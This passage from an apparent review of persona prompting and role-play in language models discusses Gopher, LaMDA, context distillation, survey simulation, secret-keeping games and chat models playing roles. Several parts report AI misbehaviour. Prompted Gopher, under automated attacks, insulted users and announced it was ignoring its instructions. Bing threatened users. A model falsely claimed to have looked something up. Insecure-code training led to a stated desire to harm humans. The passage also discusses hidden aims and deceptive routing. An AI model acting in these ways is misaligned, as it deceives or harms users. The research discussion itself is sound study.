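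The Gopher prompt was shorter, at about 800 tokens. It introduces "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI assistant" that is respectful, polite and inclusive and always tells the truth, and then gives a sample conversation. DeepMind compared the prompted model with a version it had fine-tuned on about 5 billion tokens of two-person dialogue from the web. Across 1,400 ratings, people preferred each version half the time, give or take 4 percentage points.

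Both models received the dialogue prompt, so this result shows that extra training on web dialogue added nothing noticeable once the prompt was present, not that prompting and tuning work equally well. That training also differed from modern post-training because it used transcripts of ordinary interviews and conversations that nobody had selected for good answers.

Both teams found that a prompt changed how toxicity (abusive or hateful language, as scored by a classifier) varies with model size. Larger models wrote more toxic text without a prompt, but when prompted, Gopher's replies tended to become slightly less toxic as the models grew, except after the most toxic questions. Askell and colleagues found a similar pattern with different models and a different classifier, so it is unlikely to be specific to one laboratory. But a prompt does not make this behaviour robust. Under automated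 attacks, the prompted Gopher insulted users and recited discriminatory jokes, and it occasionally said that it was ignoring its instructions before breaking them.

*LaMDA* (2022), a report on Google's dialogue models, has the clearest test of a role that is plainly not an assistant. The researchers started the conversation with a single greeting: "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?" For a second role, a music recommender, they used a few sample turns. They gave the same text to the base model and to LaMDA, the fine-tuned version. Crowdworkers held conversations totaling 600 turns, and others judged whether each reply was helpful and fitted the role.

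| Role | Model | In role | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | Base | 85% | 18% |
| Mount Everest | Fine-tuned | 91% | 65% |
| Music recommender | Base | 84% | 31% |
| Music recommender | Fine-tuned | 89% | 57% |

The base model kept to the role nearly as well as the tuned one, but tuning made much more difference to helpfulness. When the base model was playing Mount Everest and was asked how tall it was, it answered that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the visitor was probably not worthy of such information yet. This haughty reply is arguably good role-play, but it doesn't give the height. Part of the gap in helpfulness arose because the tuned system could consult a search engine and ranked several candidate replies before choosing one.

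### An assistant with few details

The assistant that these prompts described was a new kind of character. Edith resembles people in memoirs and interviews, but hardly any text from before 2021 records a general-purpose AI that could answer almost any question in fluent prose. In his essay *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist criticizes developers for building the assistant from a badly underspecified fictional character. In a later discussion of the essay, he adds that most of the noticeable traits of existing assistants come either from early human choices, perhaps thoughtless ones, or from models filling in details that nobody specified.

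The Gopher prompt fits this objection quite well. It gives the assistant manners and some general knowledge but no history, tastes or reasons for being helpful. When the user asks how it works, the scripted answer is that it is a large language model that predicts the next word from the words before it. nostalgebraist argues that such self-descriptions are self-referential and leave the character undetermined, because describing a character as a next-word predictor gives the model very little information about which words to predict.

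Sometimes the model fills in the missing details well. The models of Askell and colleagues often avoided harmful behaviour that their prompt never mentioned. The objection is therefore mainly that the developer has not chosen the traits that appear, and may not find out about them until a user does. One reader of *the void* replies that later training at Anthropic started from a much richer description of the assistant's character. If so, the objection is weaker for newer assistants, but not for the prompts of 2021.

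### Prompting compared with tuning

A long prompt takes up context that the conversation could use, and the model has to process it every time. The Gopher prompt filled about 800 tokens of the 2,048-token context that the model was trained with. Askell and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by moving the prompt's effect into the model's weights.

Simply fine-tuning a model on the prompt changes which texts it predicts in general, whereas prompting changes what it predicts will come after one particular text. They show this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context gives 64 a very high probability. A model fine-tuned on the list does not do so at the start of a new text, although if somebody begins to count, it soon predicts the numbers that follow.

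Their alternative, context distillation, trains new weights θ to predict without the prompt what the original model predicts with it. The penalty is

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, p₀ is the original model and X is text from a large corpus. The penalty is zero when the new model behaves as if the prompt were always present. On many of the team's tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, but crowdworkers preferred the prompted version in about 53% of comparisons. A distilled model is no longer a base model in the strict sense, even though its assistant comes entirely from a text that conditioned one.

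Researchers disagree about how close prompting alone can come to full post-training. Lin and colleagues (2023) prompted base models with a few examples of the desired style. According to Kang and colleagues, this brought the models level with post-trained ones in a broad evaluation while preserving the diversity of their answers. Zhao and colleagues replied in 2024 that a gap remains. Both could be right. Prompting with clear, well-organised examples would help a model in an evaluation that rewards those qualities, but a harder evaluation might reveal what the examples leave out.

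*In-Context Alignment* (2023) describes a way to draw on many more examples. For each question the user asks, the program searches 9,716 prompts, each paired with an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and retrieves those most similar to the question. A question about tax, for example, retrieves examples about money. The program places these examples before the question, with the most similar last, and gives them up to 3,000 tokens, leaving 1,000 for the reply.

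This makes each example more relevant, but the prompt no longer describes one fixed speaker. Any coherence across topics must come from the collection, which works here because a single chat model wrote all the answers. The method also relies on that model's post-training, so it can't show how good an assistant a base model could be with only human-written examples. With recent base models, the instruction data in their base training may also partly explain why a prompted assistant performs well.

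Askell and colleagues expected a more basic limit, that prompting may only get a model to imitate some blend of what its training text contains. They wanted an assistant that is honest about its own abilities. The training text includes many modest experts, but none of them is the model itself, so a model that imitates them may sound humble and still imply that it can book a flight. Training can in principle correct such a claim by penalising it, whereas a prompt can only state the facts for the model to continue from.

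### Traits, life stories and samples of talk

An assistant needs only one persona, but many researchers want a model to stand in for particular kinds of people, for example as survey respondents. The simplest method is to list a person's traits in the prompt. Suppose the list gives the person's sex, one of eight age bands, one of 50 regions, one of 100 occupations and one of three political leanings. That makes 240,000 combinations, so in a country of 240 million adults each one fits a thousand people on average, and those people may disagree about religion, money and family.

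A list of traits can also lead a base model to describe a group instead of writing as one of its members, because text that opens with somebody's age, race and income is often a report about what such people are typically like.

In backstory conditioning, which Moon and colleagues used in a 2024 method called Anthology, the context begins with a long first-person account of a life. Each detail narrows the range of people the account could describe. Starting from a thousand people, ten independent yes-or-no details that each halve the remaining group leave about one person, and a page of memoir can contain more than ten. The narrowing will be slower in practice because real details overlap, as a childhood on a farm and an early tractor accident do, and because models tend to update too weakly on evidence. Even so, a life story narrows the range far more than a list does.

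The story also suits a base model because a memoir is a common kind of text in which one person goes on talking, so a first-person answer follows naturally from it. Kang and colleagues report that researchers can leave demographic facts out of the story and ask the simulated speaker for them afterwards without negative effects. A survey team could therefore start with many life stories, ask each speaker's age and income, and choose a set of speakers that matches the population.

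A third way is to prompt the model with samples of what a specific person has said. Kang and colleagues introduced this in 2026 and found that base models continued such conversations more like the real speakers than chat models did. Samples convey manner better than a description does, because they show how long a person's sentences are and whether she answers the question. But twenty lines about a train booking reveal very little about her politics. A backstory gives more information about her history and opinions, so the better choice depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

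Survey simulations are usually meant to match a population rather than one person. A set of simulated respondents is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of them choose an answer that 30% of real people choose. Kang and colleagues report that earlier papers found post-trained models substantially less well calibrated than base models at simulating people. They also say that simulated people's scores on personality questionnaires match human norms well, but that the correlations between traits are higher than in real people.

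The second result matters because a simulated population can match the real average for each trait but misrepresent how often traits occur together. If kind people are only slightly more likely than others to be organised in reality, but are nearly always organised in the simulation, the sample will contain too few kind, disorganised people. A survey that reports one question at a time would look accurate, but a study of how kindness relates to being organised would overstate the link. Kang and colleagues suggest that such correlations are harder to learn because they depend on rarer combinations of words in the training text.

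Even a good backstory leaves two problems. Models have trouble leaving out what a character wouldn't know, so a simulated school leaver may explain mortgages better than a real one would. People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to what they later do, and Kang and colleagues expect the same of simulated people. They recommend setting the story just after the event and asking what the person did, since people's accounts of past actions are usually more straightforward than their plans. This advice is sensible, but they don't test it.

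### How the scene breaks down

One common failure when a base model plays a part is a change of genre, in which the text stops being a conversation, as with Gopher's bare question. A dialogue prompt makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. Even the fine-tuned LaMDA, while playing Mount Everest, sometimes spoke of the mountain in the third person. *LaMDA* suggests that the model was reverting to what is most common in its training data, which is people talking as people. A stop rule doesn't prevent a change of genre. If Edith's answer turns into a short story and the next sentence is "The visitor nodded", the output never contains the visitor's name followed by a colon, so the program lets the story continue.

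Another failure is writing both sides of the conversation, which can annoy users and distort experiments. When Askell and colleagues measured toxicity, their models sometimes finished the assistant's reply and then wrote the human's response, typically thanks and praise. This friendly text lowered the toxicity scores more than the prompt did. To measure the prompt's effect, the researchers had to stop the models from generating the word that opens the human's turn.

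The model also makes up facts that the prompt doesn't specify. Describing Gopher as an assistant that "always tells the truth" makes confident, truthful-sounding answers more probable, but it can't supply knowledge that the network lacks. In one transcript in *Scaling Language Models*, the prompted model's answers include the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open women's final, a denial that South America has any French-speaking territory, and a claim to have no uncertainty. In another, the model offers to look up the history of Prague Castle and, when the user agrees, answers as if it had done so, although it had no way to look anything up. A helpful assistant in a story might well make that offer, so the model can stay in character and still mislead the user about what the system can do.

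Inventions about the character herself are different, because no outside fact makes them false. In *LaMDA*, crowdworkers who checked the model's claims against sources looked for support for a statement about Julius Caesar, but not for "I baked three cakes last week", which belonged to an improvised persona. The museum's prompt doesn't mention any shipwrecks, so Edith may tell one visitor that she lost two ships and the next that she never lost any. If the museum wants her to have one history, it will have to write that history into the prompt.

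## Role-play without a role fixed in advance

Edith's prompt doesn't mention shipwrecks. A human actor playing her could decide before the museum opened that she had lost two ships, and have that answer ready for visitors. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model makes no such decision in advance, though a visitor might assume that Edith already has a history to disclose. Their account of role-play, which mainly concerns base models, explains why her history is still undecided and what would decide it.

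### Simulator and simulacrum

The term "role-play" lets people describe a character's beliefs and wishes without attributing them to the network. Shanahan and colleagues take two more terms from *Simulators*, a 2022 forum post by a writer called janus. The simulator is the base model plus the program that samples from it and the interface around them. A simulacrum is a character in the text the simulator generates. Edith is a simulacrum, so she can hate fuss. The simulator can produce both her lines and the visitor's. On their account, it has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, not even simulated ones.

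Shanahan and colleagues think a dialogue system resembles an improvising actor. An improviser makes up her character's past on stage, whereas an actor in a scripted play usually studies it beforehand. Once the improviser has mentioned a brother, the rest of the scene must allow for him. Shanahan and colleagues call the range of characters that fit the text so far a superposition of simulacra, by which they mean an ordinary probability distribution that narrows as the text grows. They take no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly. Their distribution is much like Kang and colleagues' mixture of speakers.

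Because the prompt describes the character only briefly, the conversation can add to the description or override it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told one that it loved him. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes to familiar plots. For example, a conversation that resembles a love triangle makes the model more likely to write what a rejected lover would say. They offered this explanation after the event, and it would fit almost any outburst with a precedent in fiction.

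### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot has answered that its object is alive, smaller than a horse and often found in water. The user gives up, and the chatbot says it was an otter, which fits all the answers. The user then regenerates the last reply, and the chatbot says it was a beaver, which also fits. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start.

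Regenerating the reply starts from the same text, so any choice the network had stored while processing the conversation would be there again. If the network gives otter a probability of 0.6, beaver 0.3 and frog 0.1, two reveals differ with probability 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. A single game wouldn't show that no animal had been chosen, since an honest player with an otter in mind could have given all the same answers.

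Different reveals show that nothing had fixed the object, though one may still have been more likely than the others. Identical reveals are much weaker evidence that the object was fixed. If the otter had a probability of 0.95 on each reveal, ten reveals would have about a 60% chance of all naming it. At temperature 0, they would nearly always agree, even if the otter were only slightly more likely than any other object.

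The argument implies that a persona's details remain undecided until the prompt or the conversation settles them. Edith can sound like a woman with a long past and give consistent answers, but the number of ships she lost is undecided until a sentence states it.

Regenerating a reply can also show what a prompt has fixed. Shanahan and colleagues suggest using regeneration to distinguish invented facts from outdated information. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will consistently name France as the champions when playing a knowledgeable assistant. An invented fact tends to change between attempts. If Edith gives a different number of lost ships each time, the museum can tell that its prompt doesn't settle the number.

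In a footnote, they add that the system could easily close this gap by recording the object in a monologue hidden from the user, or in encoded form in the visible conversation. The record would then be in the context for every later reply.

### Asking for the secret during the game

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a chat model a list of ten numbers or ten entities, told it to choose one secretly, and had a second model question it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which item it had chosen, while the original game continued without that question. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, so that random sampling would not explain a change in the reported choice.

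The table gives the average rate at which the named target changed, per turn of the game.

| Model, after Luo and colleagues | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Entities | Entities, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | – | 23% | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

In every condition with a reported figure, the number changed in at least 94% of games. Some changes may follow from the game itself. If the model names 37 in one copy of the game and then answers in the original that its number is above 50, it has to name a different number in the next copy. The visible answers can stay consistent even when the number changes. GPT-4o changed its number at 43% of turns, but a judge model found no contradictions in its games.

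Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as drift in the model's internal belief, and report that models keep to the target if the context states it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that the models had no such belief. He told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and answer only "DONE". Every run had the same text at that point, and so the same internal state, but the later answers were spread across all ten options.

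When Shkolnikov wrote a choice into the context and labelled it secret, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. When he let a model name an option and kept that answer in the history, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases. This is one researcher's work on two mid-sized models, but the comparison is well designed because it shows that the models could keep to a choice once it was in the context.

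He found that the model's explanations similarly matched whichever option it had sampled. When a simulated vegetarian explains why she gave up meat, she may likewise be giving a reason for a trait that was randomly sampled one sentence earlier.

### Adding up the yes answers

Another test doesn't require the model to reveal its secret. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. Anyone who has a number in mind and is honest says yes to exactly one of these questions. The number may vary between conversations, but the rates must still satisfy

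P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models denied nearly every number, even though the conversation included a statement from them that they had thought of one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating whether a guess was likely to be right, and a guess among ten numbers is usually wrong.

Llama 3.1 405B had a total of 1.2 and one version of GPT-4o had 1.09, but a total near 1 can be a coincidence. That GPT-4o version had a total of 2.18 when the numbers ran from 1 to 3, and 0.08 when they ran from 1 to 20.

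The same sum can test a persona. Someone could ask Edith in fresh conversations whether she grew up in Cornwall, in Norfolk, and so on through all the counties. If she comes from only one place in each conversation, the yes rates add up to no more than 1. The sum would exceed 1 if she were too agreeable to contradict the person asking.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o play a longer game, with up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with other things in size, weight or hardness. It finished 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. They attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still finished only 27.5% without a contradiction. Most of the contradictions must have had another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

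### Models that reason in hidden text

Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, usually where the user can't see it, so they could write the kind of note that Shanahan and colleagues describe. But reasoning did not reliably help in Luo and colleagues' games. When the target was a number, it changed more often with reasoning for Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and less often for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The pattern was different when the target was an entity. Luo and colleagues could not run Claude's reasoning version at temperature 0, so random sampling may explain some of its changes of target.

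One likely reason is that chat systems usually discard hidden reasoning between turns, so the next turn begins without the note. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the program keeps that reasoning. Four open reasoning models hosted games of Hangman or played a patient with a hidden illness for a student to diagnose.

After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the conversation so far. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and denied the other candidates. The ranges below cover the four models, with 50 games for each model and task.

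| What the program kept between turns, after Baldelli and colleagues | Hangman passed | Diagnosis passed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All the hidden reasoning as well | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Qwen3 32B had the two lowest scores with private text, 16% and 18%, and tended to disclose the diagnosis to the student. Keeping a secret required only a short private note, typically under 100 tokens. Four existing memory systems scored no more than 14% on Hangman. They were designed mainly to store and retrieve what people have already said in a conversation, and the secret word had never appeared there.

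Hidden text can also produce a consistent answer without any earlier choice. Huang and colleagues gave models a trick in which the player thinks of four numbers, copies them, then moves some and removes others. At the end, the last remaining number should match one set aside earlier. Non-reasoning models that had to answer directly matched the numbers in at most 26% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1 matched them in all 150 and o3-mini in 145.

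The replies before the final question were scripted and contained no numbers, so the reasoning models must have made up the four numbers at the end and then worked through the whole routine. A simulated witness could likewise have no account of last Tuesday until somebody asked for one, and then reason her way to a consistent account.

### Choices that the weights can fix

Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model with access only to the visible conversation cannot keep a secret. Suppose a Hangman board shows two blanks followed by two Zs, which fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The host must say yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". A model with only the visible text gives the same probabilities in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

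The proof assumes that the same visible text could go with either word. This assumption fails for a model that always uses "jazz" after the same opening. Such a model could answer every guess correctly without a note, because its weights and the opening together would determine the word.

Models have strong favourites, even when nobody has told them what to prefer. *Forty Questions* (2026) lists prompts for one-word answers, such as a bird, a dessert or a villain, and reports that 25 such answers were enough to identify, with 96 to 98% accuracy, which of 94 models had given them. A character trait can be stable in the same way, even if the context doesn't state it, when nearly every speaker the model would produce there has that trait.

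The network can also lean towards one answer before that answer appears in the text. In tests on Qwen3, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that the model's preference between yes and no became stable before it answered. The conversation may therefore leave a fact about a character unsettled even when the network is almost certain to give one answer. The twenty-questions argument is stronger for details that vary between runs, such as a home town, than for traits that nearly always come out the same.

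### Different people or an error?

Kang and colleagues do not consider such variation between runs a model error, and their view applies to Edith too. If Edith lost two ships in one run and none in another, both versions can be plausible keepers of the Carrow Point light.

This reply works when the prompt left the matter open, each run is coherent, and the user wants a range of people. A researcher who simulates a thousand lighthouse keepers should worry if they all lost two ships. Each answer also has to be about as common across runs as it is among real people. The models that Huang and colleagues tested said yes to 7 far more often than to other numbers, which may partly match the population, since people also favour 7.

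The reply fails within a single conversation, where the character has to stay consistent. A student who questions a simulated patient for ten minutes, for example, needs the patient's symptoms to fit one illness throughout. The reply also fails when the prompt already specifies the detail in question, or when the user needs the same character in a later conversation.

A mixture of players cannot explain the missing yes answers either. Suppose each conversation has a different player, and 30% of the players have chosen 7. Then 30% say yes to 7, and the yes rates for all ten numbers add up to 1. A total near 0 doesn't fit any mixture of honest players who have each chosen a number. But a mixture does predict the spread of answers Shkolnikov got when asking for the secret number.

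All these experiments needed models that follow instructions, so the evidence comes from chat models. If post-training gives a model much the same personality in every context, as Kang and colleagues hold, then one assistant playing different games produced the different numbers, rather than different people. The argument from the text itself also applies to base models, because a note that isn't in the context can't influence the next token in either kind of model.

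### Who is speaking?

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model has no authentic voice behind the character it makes up as the text goes along, and that "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, users who get a chatbot to abuse them have brought out another character, not the system's true nature. Shanahan and colleagues are less sure about models after reinforcement learning, where they think the distinction between simulator and simulacrum may start to break down.

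Marks and colleagues extend the account to chat models. Their persona selection model holds that post-training refines a character learned in pretraining, the Assistant. If so, users are mainly talking to that character. Marks and colleagues think it's reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network.

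The best evidence offered for the persona selection model comes from training that changes more than it was meant to. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and in unrelated conversations it then expressed a desire to harm humans. According to the persona selection model, this happens because someone who slips security holes into another person's code is likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

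The wider change does not occur when the prompts in the training data explicitly request insecure code, even though the code is the same. Writing bad code on request does not indicate malice, so the explanation predicts both results, while one based on the code alone would not.

Other evidence is harder to assess. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its hidden reasoning that the sum was correct, began its reply by denying this, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network was trying to portray a coherent Assistant and failed. That may be right, but little evidence could count against the theory if any behaviour that doesn't suit a character counts as a failed portrayal.

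They are themselves unsure how complete it is, and they describe several possibilities:

- On the operating-system view, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.
- On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects a character to suit the situation. In their example, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case the system misleads the user although no character lies.
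- On the shoggoth view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as a mask.

Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona selection model becoming a worse guide in that time, though they call this an intuitive judgement. They expect that much more post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character.

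Some philosophers look for a more stable conversational partner, one whose apparent beliefs and desires are coherent and last through a conversation, as Chalmers's criteria require. Such a speaker could be real enough for us to attribute beliefs to it, even if it began as a role. Newer evidence for repeatable personas, which Beckmann and Butlin discuss, also supports this view.

The table lists tests that could help decide between the positions. Most are inferred from the positions rather than proposed by their defenders.

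| Position | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play all the way down | No speaker recurs once the context stops suggesting one | The same preference shows through many unrelated characters |
| Persona selection | Training on one behaviour brings out others that accompany it in people or fiction | Training produces combinations that no plausible character would have |
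| Router | A model that denies knowing about the 2024 Olympics also loses its other knowledge of events after 2020 in that reply | It denies the Olympics but discusses other events of 2024 |
| Shoggoth | One aim persists across characters, even where it makes them less believable | Text outside the chat layout shows no aim beyond plausible continuation |
| A stable conversational partner | Beliefs and desires inferred early in a conversation predict later choices | Each new topic needs a new exception |

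Two observations by Marks and colleagues show how difficult it is to choose. In one, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the chat layout, and it continued the text as part of a programming notebook's data file. Neither the Assistant nor any other speaker with aims appeared, which is evidence against a strong form of the shoggoth view.

In the other observation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished user message rather than reply to it. In the message, the user offers two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and says that a coin will decide between them. In one example, the model completed the sentence with "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The bias appeared across many of the 50 versions tested, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50% of the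 time.

Marks and colleagues can explain this in several ways. The network may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits may have spread to text by other speakers, or the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The result shows that post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines. It doesn't contradict Shanahan and colleagues' claim about base models, since the base model showed little bias.

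The twenty-questions argument is weaker against Chalmers's criteria than it may seem. People often have no view on a question until somebody asks, and this doesn't show that there is no person there. A speaker can be stable even if she hasn't decided a detail in advance, as long as she keeps to her answer afterwards and it fits what she has already said. The argument would be stronger if her apparent beliefs and desires, and not only the number of ships she lost, changed whenever someone regenerated the reply.

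## What is lost when a chat assistant plays someone else

Suppose the museum replaces its base model with a chat model. The system prompt, the developer's instructions at the top of the chat, begins "You are Edith, who kept the Carrow Point light for thirty years." For a base model, that sentence is the start of a document, and it makes a lighthouse keeper's lines more probable. A chat model already has a default speaker, the Assistant, and post-training has trained the model to treat such a sentence as an instruction to that speaker. The model then predicts what the Assistant would write if a developer asked it to play Edith, and the reply may sound like Edith or like an AI that knows a lot about lighthouses.

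Lu and colleagues found both full and partial performances for many of their 275 roles. In a partial performance, the speaker showed some of the role's attributes but still presented itself as an AI. For each role, they computed a separate vector for each kind of performance that occurred at least ten times. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model, so in every model at least 102 roles produced both kinds. Ten answers out of 1,200 is a low threshold, so the count shows how many roles were affected rather than how often partial performances occurred.

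### An economist from Alibaba

For a closer test, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis, the activation direction that separates the default Assistant from other roles. These roles included researcher, debugger and lawyer, which the models usually played while still identifying as an AI. Each role had four system prompts and five questions about the speaker, such as "Who are you?" The researchers steered the models away from the Assistant by different amounts.

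When Qwen 3 32B played an economist and was asked where it came from, it named Alibaba's Tongyi Lab as its developer. With steering, it answered São Paulo. As a debugger, it gave its name as Qwen until steering turned it into Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and stronger steering turned it into a debugger called C-17 who prayed to the god of the code.

The three models replaced the Assistant with different kinds of characters. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life. Gemma 2 27B played nonhuman characters more often than human ones, and Llama 3.3 70B played both about equally. At the extreme, Llama and Gemma both shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

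Only the activations changed, not the prompt, so this is good evidence that the chat model can still produce an economist with a birthplace and that its default character suppresses her. Naming Alibaba may not have been a mistake, though, because "You are an economist" could also describe an AI that does economics. Developers also train models to answer questions about their identity in a set way, so these questions probably bring out the Assistant more than a question about inflation would. Steering is an imperfect remedy because it added São Paulo, which nobody asked for, and slightly stronger steering replaces the economist with a mystic.

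### A preschooler and the square root of 27

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traces how a persona prompt changes a single answer. The system prompt told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student, and the user asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without a system prompt, it gave the correct answer, 3√3.

Features are patterns in the model's activations that respond to something recognisable, such as a child talking. An attribution graph shows how features raised or lowered one another and affected the output. In this case, the words "preschool student" activated features for preschool-age children, although the prompt mentions neither age nor childhood. These activated features for role-playing as a child, which raised the probability of "I don't know". Some of these features respond to children speaking, and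 others to the Assistant playing a part on request.

Steering a single child-related feature changed the model's persona. When asked its age, the unsteered model replied that it was Claude, an AI created by Anthropic. With that feature steered at triple strength, it replied, "I'm 5 years old!"

The graph suggests that the role left the answer in the network but made a competing answer more probable. It also shows that the result differs from a base model's because the chat model draws on what it learned about children and on a trained habit of performing when told to. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and one graph of one question can't show how other personas work.

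### The same model before and after post-training

Kang and colleagues compared base models with the chat models made from them, using seven pairs from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model wrote a person's next turn in a real conversation, eight times per conversation. The base model received the transcript as plain text, ending with the speaker's label. The chat model received the same transcript with an instruction to continue as that person. The comparison therefore reflects how each kind of model is usually prompted, as well as the difference in weights.

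The conversations came from five corpora. Reddit supplied discussions between people, and WildChat and LMSYS-Chat supplied people's conversations with chatbots. In MultiWOZ, people look for restaurants and other services, and in DialOp they plan a trip with somebody's help. The main results concern the three pairs of models with more than 10 billion parameters.

Post-training made real human replies less probable under the models. Human replies on Reddit had a perplexity of 10.7 under the Mistral 24B base model and 13.4 under its chat version. Perplexity rose from 12.9 to 32.2 for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 13.3 to 86.0 for Qwen3 14B, whose post-trained version is a reasoning model. The chat models' own replies had much lower perplexity under those same models, only 2.8 for Qwen2.5 14B.

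Kang and colleagues argue that a good model of human conversation should give its own samples about the same perplexity as human text. They describe the base models as near parity, but the base models gave their own samples higher perplexity than human text. Under Mistral, its own Reddit replies had a perplexity of 17.2, compared with 10.7 for human replies. On WildChat the figures were 9.0 and 3.6, a larger ratio. A model that gives its own samples higher perplexity than human text is probably spreading its probabilities too widely, so some of the variation among its simulated speakers is noise.

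They compared whole collections of replies with a score called MAUVE. An embedding model converts each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and a program groups similar replies. The program then compares how often human and generated replies fall into each group. The score is 1 if the two collections are indistinguishable, and it falls if the model leaves out kinds of replies that people write or produces kinds that people rarely write. The table covers the three larger pairs. The last column is for a tandem model, in which a Mistral base model writes candidate replies and a Qwen3 chat model chooses one.

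| Corpus | Base models | Chat models | Tandem model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.77–0.90 | 0.93 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.50–0.87 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.60–0.83 | 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67–0.71 | 0.51–0.75 | 0.87 |
| DialOp | 0.56–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 | 0.57 |

On the first three corpora, the base models score 0.95 to 0.97 and every chat model scores lower. The result is weaker where the speaker has a task to complete. On MultiWOZ, the base and chat models' score ranges overlap, and on DialOp even the best base model is far from human.

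### Less variety and too many requests

Kang and colleagues measured how much a simulated person varies across runs by computing a Vendi score for the eight replies to each conversation. The score estimates how many of the eight are effectively different in meaning. On Reddit, the larger base models scored between 6.2 and 6.4, while their chat versions scored 5.1, 4.1 and 3.3. Simulating a thousand Reddit users with the chat model that scored 3.3 would produce far fewer than a thousand different people.

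A judge who reads one reply at a time can't see this loss. Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test in which judges took a GPT model for the human in about 70% of cases. They point out that a model can win such a test by always giving the most human-sounding reply, although real people give many kinds of reply, some of which sound odd. Guessing would give 50%, so the 70% result shows that the judges could tell the model and the human apart but usually mislabeled which was which.

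Chat models also revealed the traveller's preferences too early. In DialOp, each simulated traveller had a private list of preferences. One traveller's ten preferences included outdoor seating because of Covid. The helper opened by asking how the traveller was. The human and the base model both replied that they were fine and thanked the helper. The chat model replied that it was in town for the day and asked for recommendations, preferably Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating.

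An annotating model counted 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn for the chat models, 0.9 to 1.2 for the base models and 0.9 for the humans. The chat models' counts are three to seven times the human figure, but this overstates the difference. Kang and colleagues note that the chat models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier to spot than the base models' paraphrases. Judging by the opening turn, a plausible reason for the remaining excess is that a model trained to follow instructions treats the list as points to cover, while a traveller would mention a preference only if it came up.

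The Qwen2.5 models are an exception. For MultiWOZ, the researchers labelled what each turn does, such as giving information, making a request or saying thank you, and measured how far the distribution of labels in simulated turns was from that in human turns. On single turns, the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B was closer to people than the base model, with a distance of 0.119 compared with 0.175. Over sequences of three turns, the two were nearly equal, at 0.321 for the chat version and 0.325 for the base model. The smaller Qwen2.5 pair showed the same pattern, and the Qwen3 8B chat model was also closer to people than its base version on single turns.

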